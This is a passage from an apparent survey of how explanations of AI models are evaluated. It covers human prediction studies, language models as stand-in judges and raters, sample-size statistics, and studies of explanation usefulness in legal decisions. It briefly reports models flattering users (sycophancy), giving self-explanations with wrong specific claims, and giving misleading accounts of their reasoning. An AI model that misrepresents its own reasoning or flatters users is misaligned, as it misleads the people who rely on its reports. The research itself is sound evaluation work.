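|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Odd model | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Odd model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 63% | 72% |

For the good model on ordinary passages, integrated gradients beat plain gradients by 84% to 79%. For the odd model, plain gradients did better, by 69% to 58%. A researcher who tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients, which did worse when people could not rely on their expectations.

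The group without explanations showed the clearest sign of belief bias. For the odd model, these participants gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw the model's selection after every question. Participants who saw plain gradients gave the correct answer only 6% of the time.

The reversal is less certain. When González and colleagues included the first 15 predictions, plain gradients did better in all four settings, by 82% to 71% for the good model on ordinary passages. They had chosen to exclude those predictions after seeing that accuracy rose at around 15 examples. So integrated gradients may take longer to learn, and their advantage with the good model depends on where participants' training ends. Each of the 12 combinations of model, passages and explanation also had only about ten participants, so a few unusually careful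 people could shift a result.

People could see the highlights while predicting the model's answer, and the highlights often included that answer, so some participants may have picked a highlighted phrase without learning how the model worked. González and colleagues limited this by always highlighting ten words. They defend showing explanations at test time because they doubt that people can learn a model's behavior from a few examples, and think that people without explanations would fall back on their own beliefs. This is a fair objection to withholding explanations, but testing people on changed inputs would avoid both problems.

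In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model that would perform better. When choosing between the good model and the odd one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When choosing between the good model and a mediocre one, they were right 52% of the time with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing, and 85% with plain gradients. In about half of their comments on integrated gradients in the harder comparison, participants complained of irrelevant highlights. González and colleagues acknowledge that those highlights might still be more faithful, and that experts might make better use of them.

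They recommend testing models of varying quality, removing ambiguous questions, reducing time pressure and, where the task allows, using invented settings that nobody has beliefs about. Time pressure is a particular concern with crowd workers, who earn more per hour by answering quickly.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. Their predictions correlated with measurements taken inside the model, but they substantially overestimated desirable traits and somewhat underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. Testers should therefore record the direction of people's errors as well as how many they make.

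Good predictions do not prove that people understand the model either, as the earlier "suspense" rule showed. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants who described an algorithm's objective completely correctly predicted 97.5% of its behavior. But 8% of participants were at least 80% accurate even though their description matched the true objective poorly or not at all. Asking people to write down the rule they are using reveals such cases.

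### Letting people edit the input

Arora and colleagues gave 173 participants a more active task, working with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance, so participants had few firm beliefs to rely on. The models were right almost 90% of the time.

Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the opinion expressed about the hotel. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. During training they also saw highlights, which changed with each edit. At test time they still saw the confidence but not the highlights. With 30 reviews and an average of 7.5 edits to each, a participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

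Two of the explanations came from a simpler model. Arora and colleagues had BERT, the main classifier, label thousands of extra reviews, then trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model gave each word a fixed weight and agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. One group saw highlights based on these weights, and another saw the same highlights plus lists of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

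| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Fall in confidence at test (points) | Labels changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and the word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, but the word lists more than doubled the share of labels people could change. The linear model's highlights alone had no statistically significant effect at the 5% level. In a separate comparison, people lowered a linear classifier's confidence by 3.0 points more when shown its true weights than when shown no explanation. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but their 95% interval, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

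The guesses and the edits give different results because they require different knowledge. A person has to weigh all the evidence in a review to guess the output, but can lower BERT's confidence by knowing just a few words that matter. Editing is therefore a more sensitive test of partial knowledge. It also provides some evidence that the lists were accurate about BERT, because the edits changed BERT's output. But someone who can change a label by swapping words from a list may know nothing about how the model combines them, so an editing test doesn't replace a prediction test.

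### Letting people ask questions

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies and notes that most explanations are still static. Some newer systems let people ask about the model in ordinary language. In *TalkToModel* (2022), participants answered questions such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. They were more accurate with a dialogue system than with a dashboard that offered similar functions.

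Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel with a single language model and kept the underlying explanations. The 30 participants in their study completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. However, a language model can misreport the explanation it passes on. In separate tests, the underlying explanation fully supported SimXAI's replies about 92% to 94% of the time, but those tests did not measure whether the explanation itself was faithful.

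Participants in these studies could consult the system while they answered, so the results show how well people can look up facts about a model, but not whether they can predict its behavior afterwards. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested whether people could do this by removing the assistance. Their 42 participants worked through 16 cases with a model that predicts bicycle rentals, using graphs of how each factor affected its predictions. Some could question an assistant based on a language model, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

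Participants then answered multiple-choice questions without either kind of help. They got about 48% right on how the model behaved and 33% right on where it went wrong, well above the 20% and 17% expected from guessing, but the two groups did not differ. Many had used the help very little. With about 21 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

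There is better evidence that conversation helps people understand an explanation. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), participants had to choose the best of three neural networks that gave identical outputs for different reasons, so their beliefs about the right output could not help them. They chose better after discussing the explanations with an expert. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit when a trained model answered participants' questions. Their study used image classifiers and had three groups of 20 people.

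The evidence for text models is weaker. *InterroLang* (2023) reports that people correctly predicted between 84% and 95% of outputs, depending on the type of explanation. But four of the six participants had co-written the paper, and nobody made predictions without explanations, so it is impossible to calculate how much the explanations helped. Some explanations that participants rated as helpful had led them to the wrong prediction.

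### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in confidence

Hong and Roth ran the most relevant recent test of self-explanations. They used yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4, now an old model, answered each question and explained its answer, either in a chain of thought or afterwards. Participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question.

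The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up question. In the second, they also saw the explanation. There were 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up, and participants made 100 predictions for each kind in each phase.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
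|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

People's overall accuracy rose by 2 points, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Such a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy could be dangerous if people acted on their predictions. Some of the rise may have come from seeing every question a second time, since the phases were always in the same order.

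Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. They helped little when the follow-up was almost a paraphrase of the original, because participants already expected the same answer. Some explanations misled participants. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe cases like this, in which a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

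People did worse than chance at predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that reversed an assumption. One asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. GPT-4 often kept its original answer even though the change seemed to require a new one.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models as stand-in judges. Explanations appeared to help these judges far more than they helped people, raising accuracy by about 31 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, averaged over the explanations of three models. But the comparison with people is unfair, because the model judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. In one typical comparison, explanations raised the stronger judge's overall accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mostly because it attempted 91.9% of the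 questions instead of 76.8%. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

On the questions that people also answered, the weaker judge made the same prediction as the person 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger judge's agreement averaged about 57% in both phases. Agreement by chance would be 50%, so neither judge was a good substitute for these participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that such judges can bypass the explanation.

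### How many predictions a study needs

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions by both people and judges. For people, the data are too few to support this. Suppose first that all 700 or so predictions in each phase were independent. The standard error of a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n predictions, is

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) / 700] = 0.026

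The observed gain of 2 points is therefore smaller than its standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −3 to +7 points. The standard errors for individual kinds of follow-up question, with 100 predictions per phase, are 5 to 7 points, so the ranking of the kinds is unreliable.

A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of predictions it needs in each condition is

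n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.469 / 0.02² ≈ 9,200

That is 13 times as many as Hong and Roth had. If each person made about 25 predictions in each phase, as in their study, it would take almost 370 people.

Their predictions were not independent, however, and this matters in two ways. Each person answered the same question twice, so the analysis can ignore answers that stayed the same and count only those that changed. If a share b of the answers changed from wrong to right and a share c from right to wrong, the gain is b − c, and

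standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Suppose 6% of answers changed from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. The standard error would then be 1.2 points, so the 2-point gain would still not be quite significant, but a study would need only about 2,000 pairs of answers to detect it. If 16% changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong, the gain would be the same, but a study would need about 5,900 pairs. Readers can't do this calculation for Hong and Roth's study because its totals don't show how many answers changed. Researchers should always report how many answers changed in each direction.

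Repeated answers from one person have the opposite effect because, like ratings, they tend to be similar. When a study gives explanations to one group and not to another, the usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 25 answers each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.2, and the 9,200 predictions become about 20,000. In a paired study, general ability largely cancels out, but a similar correction applies if explanations help some people more than others.

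Questions also repeat. All of Hong and Roth's predictions concern the same 50 original questions, so adding participants would not show whether the result holds for other questions. Hase and Bansal accounted for repeated participants and questions by drawing many random samples of both from their data, recalculating the gain each time, and using the spread of the results as the margin of error. A statistical model with separate terms for each person and each question also accounts for both kinds of repetition.

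Before recruiting anyone, a tester should decide how large a gain would make the explanation worth providing. The required number of predictions falls with the square of the gain, so detecting a rise from 61.4% to 71.4% takes only about 350 independent predictions per condition. If only a gain that large would matter, the tester can run a small pilot study to estimate how many answers change and how similar each person's answers are, then adjust the 350 before the main study.

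## Using language models in place of human judges

Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points can take thousands of predictions from hundreds of people. Many researchers therefore have a language model make the predictions or give the ratings. A model is cheap enough to use on a very large scale. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared about 400,000 pairs of predictions, one made with an explanation and one without. A model also has no memory of earlier questions in a new session, so it can make both predictions without the first affecting the second. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same model as long as its developer keeps that version available.

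Before replacing human judges with a model, a tester needs evidence that the model's predictions depend on the explanation and that its results match those of the people it replaces. Evidence of a match is often missing or discouraging. In Hong and Roth's test, for example, the weaker judge agreed with people on only about 60% of yes-or-no predictions. Sun substitutes a trained model for human understanding and justifies this with an earlier finding that scores from such models correlate with people's ratings of usefulness. That correlation may not hold for a different judge, task or form of explanation.

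### Precision and its missing baseline

In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* proposed two scores for counterfactual simulation with written explanations. Precision measures how often the observer's predictions are right, and generality measures how widely the explanation applies beyond the original input. A changed input counts as unsimulatable if the explanation supports no prediction for it.

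Suppose a classifier labels a review negative and explains that the reviewer found the plot dull. A tester writes ten altered versions of the review. The explanation implies a label for six of them, and the classifier gives the implied label to five of those six. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, and the other four versions do not affect it. If all six were near-copies of the original, generality would be low.

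Precision has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether someone who never saw the explanation would have predicted the same five labels. If they would have, the explanation added nothing. Precision also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. In one of the 2023 examples, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but to predict the answer, the observer also has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

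### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the baseline and divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise a judge's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, a net reduction of one third in its errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the error rate without explanations allows fairer comparisons between models that are easy and hard to predict, but it can make a small gain look large, as when a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 gives 0.40. Reports should therefore include the accuracies with and without explanations.

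The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets, including medical records, census records of income and dilemmas about self-driving cars, and took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each. The procedure for a medical record was:

1. The model reads a short description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
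2. The tester picks another patient from the same dataset whose record differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A judge sees both descriptions and the model's first answer, and predicts its answer for the second patient.
4. The judge predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model gives its actual answer for the second patient, and the tester scores both predictions.

Using real records avoids impossible combinations. An automatic editing method the researchers tried for comparison produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

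The normalised gain, averaged over five judges, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It also varied between datasets, from 42.8% for diabetes records to 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse. Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. A judge that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for judges given its explanations.

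All five judges were wrong after reading 5.8% to 15.1% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The researchers call such explanations highly misleading, but they counted every case in which all the judges were wrong, including any in which the judges would have been wrong without the explanation. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how often an explanation misled every judge.

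To test whether a model's own explanation contained information that another model's would not, the researchers replaced it with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The judges had to predict the model's answer for a version of the employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

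On average, though, the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. In every family, explanations from another family provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The researchers see the remainder as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own reasoning. That may be right, but most of the gain came from information that another model could have supplied.

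Another part of the gain may come from correcting the judges' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. In cases where the model kept its answer, judges wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Testers should therefore also report the accuracy of a judge that always repeats the model's first answer, since an explanation that only discourages wrong predictions of change might do no better than this baseline.

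### Unexpected behavior in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from explanations in tests of behavior that occurs in ordinary use. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. An investigator, also a language model, looks for unexpected behavior and edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. A separate check then scores how well the experiments support the conclusion. One evaluation run cost about $3,300 and produced 1,700 to 2,000 investigations.

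In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B wrote in an explanation of some code that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The programmer had named the function's parameters "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

In the prediction test, a judge reads the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The judge then gives the probability that the claim is true. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought each was plausible enough to test. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen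 true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues let judges consult three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the scores for claims about Gemma-3-27B.

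| Judge | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation, and it did clearly worse with two of them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for three of 479 true claims.

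Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behavior. Five judges, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with these self-explanations than with the conversation alone. After the two models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped the weakest judges but misled the strongest, because they contained specific claims that were often wrong.

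### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 29.2% in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and no gain with CHIVE, although Karvonen and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference. A patient record has about a dozen features, and an explanation of a diagnosis usually names the ones that mattered. The changed record differs in one or two features from that same list. The conversations in CHIVE are long, and the cause may be something nobody would think to mention, such as the name of a parameter. The judges also started with different information. With CHIVE they read the model's whole response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add, while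 the judges of patient records saw only the model's answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides evidence for this view from a smaller test, which used written questions about social stereotypes instead of records. With the same five judges, the normalised gain fell from 35.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 34.9% to 2.9% for Gemma-3-27B. However, a language model wrote the changed questions, so the fall could come from either the task or how the inputs were changed.

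The choice of changed inputs probably matters too. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as the researchers let the second record differ in more features, up to five. CHIVE's inputs are difficult in another way, since its false claims are all plausible alternatives to the true cause, while records that happen to differ in two features are not selected to be misleading.

Stronger judges also gain less from explanations. On the records, the three weaker judges gained 11 to 12 points in accuracy and the two stronger ones about 5. The stronger judges had less room to improve, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because their normalised gains were also lower, at about 23% to 24% compared with 33% to 36%. Judge strength alone can't explain the CHIVE result, though, because Gemma-3-12B, a weak judge, also gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

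The most likely explanation is therefore that the tasks were easier and the test inputs more helpful. Self-explanations can describe how a model weighs a few listed features, but there is little evidence that they reveal the cause of a surprising mistake. Developers who want explanations for debugging should give more weight to the CHIVE result, while people who use a model to sort structured records should rely more on the other study but check its result on their own records.

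### Chains of thought, reasons and highlighted sentences

Using a language model as the judge makes it practical to compare many kinds of explanation on the same questions. In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did this with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Three small models answered the first question in each pair, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second. The highlights came from a method related to SHAP, and the researchers turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highlighted text. The table gives the lowest and highest gains among the three models, counting only predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

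| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence, with its top words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Highlights that a language model rewrote fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, produced a similar pattern for the one model the researchers tested it on. Fluent wording did not help, and single words gave the judge too little context.

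Chains of thought can help the judge by supplying facts about the passage or the task, so their large gain does not show that they describe the model especially well. One chain noted that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which settled the second question, about when that office was founded. Chains also helped the judge predict models that had not written them. Chains from Llama-3 raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama-3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage or the task rather than about Llama-3.

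The ranking of explanation types also depends on the task. On patient and income records, the Qwen models' ordinary explanations, which averaged 135 words, helped judges more than their chains of thought, which averaged 722. Evaluators should not use a ranking from one kind of question to choose which explanations people see for another.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, with and without explanations, to measure how much the explanations helped. For chains of thought, the gains roughly followed the judge's gains. For highlights, the two measures were weakly or negatively related. Each comparison covered only three models and two ways of scoring, so the evidence of disagreement is tentative. Still, two automatic versions of a prediction test may not measure the same thing, and the paper does not establish how closely either matches human understanding.

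### Judges that solve the task themselves

A judge can also predict well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes tests with classifiers that label news topics, emotions, film reviews and people's occupations. The classifiers were right on half of the test texts, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet judges that knew only the task and the names of the labels scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they matched the classifier on every text it got right, they must have made the same mistake as the classifier on more than 40% of the texts it got wrong (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

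When a language model judge could easily label the text itself, explanations changed few of its predictions, even when the explanations were very different. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". The main entry from another method was about professors and doctorates, and it counted against the label. The judge's average score was 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explanations made the clearest difference for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the judge could not label the text so easily itself. Explicitly telling the judge to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

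One remedy is to replace the names of the labels with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. The judge then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But this rewards any explanation that reveals the names. The researchers created one that only revealed the names, for instance by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

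They recommend including many of the classifier's errors, adding a baseline that reveals only the labels, and using several judges. A tester can also swap the explanations between texts at random. If the judge's accuracy stays the same, the judge was not using the information in the explanations about each text.

### Language models as raters

A language model can also rate explanations on a scale, which is faster than recruiting human raters and requires only a prompt with the criteria. Its ratings, like people's, can measure clarity or plausibility but not faithfulness.

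Researchers usually check a language model's ratings by having people rate a sample of the same explanations. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 model rate explanations of image classifications from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Three researchers then rated 192 of the 4,608 explanations, with two rating each one. The table compares the model's ratings with the average of the two human ratings.

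| Criterion | Rank correlation with people | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the important features | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Readable for non-experts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Follows the requested format | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Names features that rule out the other labels | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Logical | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Specific | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Concise | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.38 | 0.47 |
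| Counts things correctly | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Six of the nine correlations are above 0.60, which Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues treat as substantial agreement. These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the judge evaluates explanations. The sample mixed four formats, from ordinary sentences to formal logic, and the judge's average readability rating was 3.97 for formal logic and at least 4.92 for the other formats. The judge could achieve a good correlation partly by recognising the format, and may do worse at comparing two explanations written in ordinary sentences. The paper also does not report how well the researchers agreed with each other, so we can't tell how close 0.74 is to the agreement between two people.

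Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues argue that the low correlation for false claims does not mean the judge is unreliable, because most explanations scored close to 5 and there was little difference between them to rank. That is a fair defence, but testers still have no good evidence that the judge can find false claims. They also propose a more lenient measure, which gives full credit for an identical rating and 0.75 for a rating one point away. A high value on this measure is weak evidence, because a judge that rated everything 4 would score at least 0.75 on any explanations that people had rated 3, 4 or 5.

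Changing the judge model can also change the result. When a Qwen model rated the same explanations from the same images, its ratings correlated with the GPT-5 model's at 0.69 for readability but only 0.17 for counting. Two models may therefore interpret the same written criterion differently.

Karvonen and colleagues tried having a language model judge whether free-form explanations had identified the cause that CHIVE found, but they considered the results unreliable. Explanations often named something close to the cause without matching it, and long ones could score well by listing many guesses. A prediction test avoids both problems because it checks the judge's prediction against the changed output.

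### Simulating individual participants

None of these studies tested the more ambitious idea of having a language model play individual participants, such as an editor with no technical training or a doctor with 20 years of experience. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used the same instructions for every rating and compared the results with the average of two researchers' ratings rather than with ratings from the intended readers.

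Simulated participants would have to match the differences between people as well as their averages. Suppose equal numbers of experts and beginners rate a technical explanation, and the experts give it 5 while the beginners give it 1. Simulated participants who all gave it 3 would match the average but no real person's rating. Simulated participants would also have to reproduce people's errors. A simulation that matched only the accuracy of Hong and Roth's participants would have missed their unjustified rise in confidence.

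### Which questions a stand-in can answer

How closely a judge has to match people depends on what the tester wants to know. For choosing between explanation methods, the judge can be more accurate than people as long as it ranks the methods in the same order. Suppose three methods raise people's accuracy by 6, 3 and 1 points, and the judge's by 15, 9 and 4. The judge's results would identify the right method but overstate how much it helps people. Agreement on only three methods is weak evidence, because a random ranking would match one time in six.

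| Question | Can a stand-in judge answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation contain information that helps predict the model? | Yes, if the gain exceeds that from another model's explanation and from always repeating the first answer |
| Does the explanation mention a particular fact, such as a planted hint? | Often, after people have checked a sample that includes enough cases of both kinds |
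| Which of several methods will help people more? | Provisionally, if several judges agree and a smaller study with people gives the same order |
| Will the intended readers find the explanation clear? | Only for the kinds of readers and explanations on which people have checked its ratings |
| How much better will people predict the model? | No, because judges start with different knowledge and may gain much more or much less |
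| Will people become overconfident, lose interest or forget what they learned? | No, unless a simulation has already reproduced these effects in similar people |

A result showing no gain needs the same caution. The judges in the CHIVE study could already predict well from the conversation alone, perhaps because they had information about the typical mistakes of language models. A newspaper editor may not know these mistakes, so an explanation that did not improve Claude Opus 4.8's predictions could still help the editor. If the newspaper had twenty explanation methods, it could test them on several model judges of different strengths, discard the methods that helped none of the judges, and then test the rest with its own editors.

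## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

An editor who can predict a classifier's labels may still publish its mistakes. To test whether an explanation is useful, a tester must have people do their own task with and without it, then compare the results. Most datasets that NLP researchers use to study explanations are unsuitable for this comparison.

### Choosing a task

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, set out five requirements for the task and the model:

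1. Somebody wants the model's output and would act on it. One popular dataset asks what a waiter does at the end of a meal, which nobody needs a model to answer.
2. The inputs are ones the model could receive in real use. A dataset of health claims fails because it supplies a professional fact-checker's report on every claim, and a new claim would not have one.
3. The task takes people real effort, or they are bad at it. Reviews of laptops that average 15 words fail because readers can judge them at a glance.
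4. Something can go wrong. Researchers can study reliance without any risk, but mistakes matter more when there is some.
5. The model is good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that it could work alone.

They applied the first four requirements to 53 English text datasets built for research on explanations. Thirty had a real application and realistic inputs, and 17 of those also required enough effort or skill. Only six of the 17 involved more than low risk, and two of the six contained badly damaged text. The remaining four cover comparing medical treatments, checking scientific claims, checking statements about contracts, and predicting decisions of India's Supreme Court. The medical dataset failed the fifth requirement because the model they trained scored only about 50% on it.

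Some of these judgments are rough. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimated effort mainly from length, and assumed that texts of up to 272 words, which take about a minute to read, need little effort. They acknowledge that a short maths problem can take longer than a minute, and that a keyword search may be enough to answer a question about a long document.

The study also needs a comparison group that sees the model's output and its confidence in that output, which most models can provide without extra work. If the comparison group works unaided instead, any improvement among people who see explanations may come from the output alone. An explanation is worth adding only if people make better decisions with it than with just the output and confidence.

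### Statements about contracts

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ran such a study on non-disclosure agreements, contracts to keep information secret. Participants had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles. They decided whether an agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The study limited them to seven minutes per statement because experts with unlimited time do this task well without help. The model was a fine-tuned Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters.

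To discourage people from accepting the model's output without thinking, the researchers hid it until participants asked for it, made them wait before they could ask, and required everyone to spend at least 90 seconds on each statement. Each of the five conditions had 35 to 40 participants. Each participant judged up to six statements, for a total of 1,108 answers across all conditions. The table shows how far the F1 score of participants with the model's help fell below that of the model alone, followed by how often participants were correct.

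| What participants saw | Gap in F1 points | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| The same, plus an invented job role and an "I don't know" option | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| All of that, plus feedback after each answer | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| All of that, plus highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
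| Feedback version, plus the three training examples that most influenced the model | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

Comparing the last two rows with the third shows the effect of the explanations, since all three conditions included feedback. Highlights narrowed the gap by 1.1 points and training examples by 0.7. With either explanation, people were right slightly more often when the model was right, but much less often when it was wrong. The model was probably wrong on only about 25 answers per condition, so the fall from 26.9% to around 15% could be due to chance. Still, these results don't suggest that the explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes.

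Participants who received explanations answered before and after seeing them, so the researchers could also count changed answers. After seeing highlights, people corrected 11 wrong answers when the model was right. But they also changed 18 correct answers to wrong ones, 15 even though the model was right and three when it was wrong.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is that an expert has to study a contract long enough to form an opinion, and by then the model's help saves little time. In their view, this difficulty has little to do with explanations.

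They therefore tried deferral, in which a second model decides which cases to pass to a person and the first model handles the rest. Their best deferral model, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, caught only 30% of the first model's mistakes. Including highlights in the input reduced the share of mistakes caught from 10% to 5% for Llama 2 and from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

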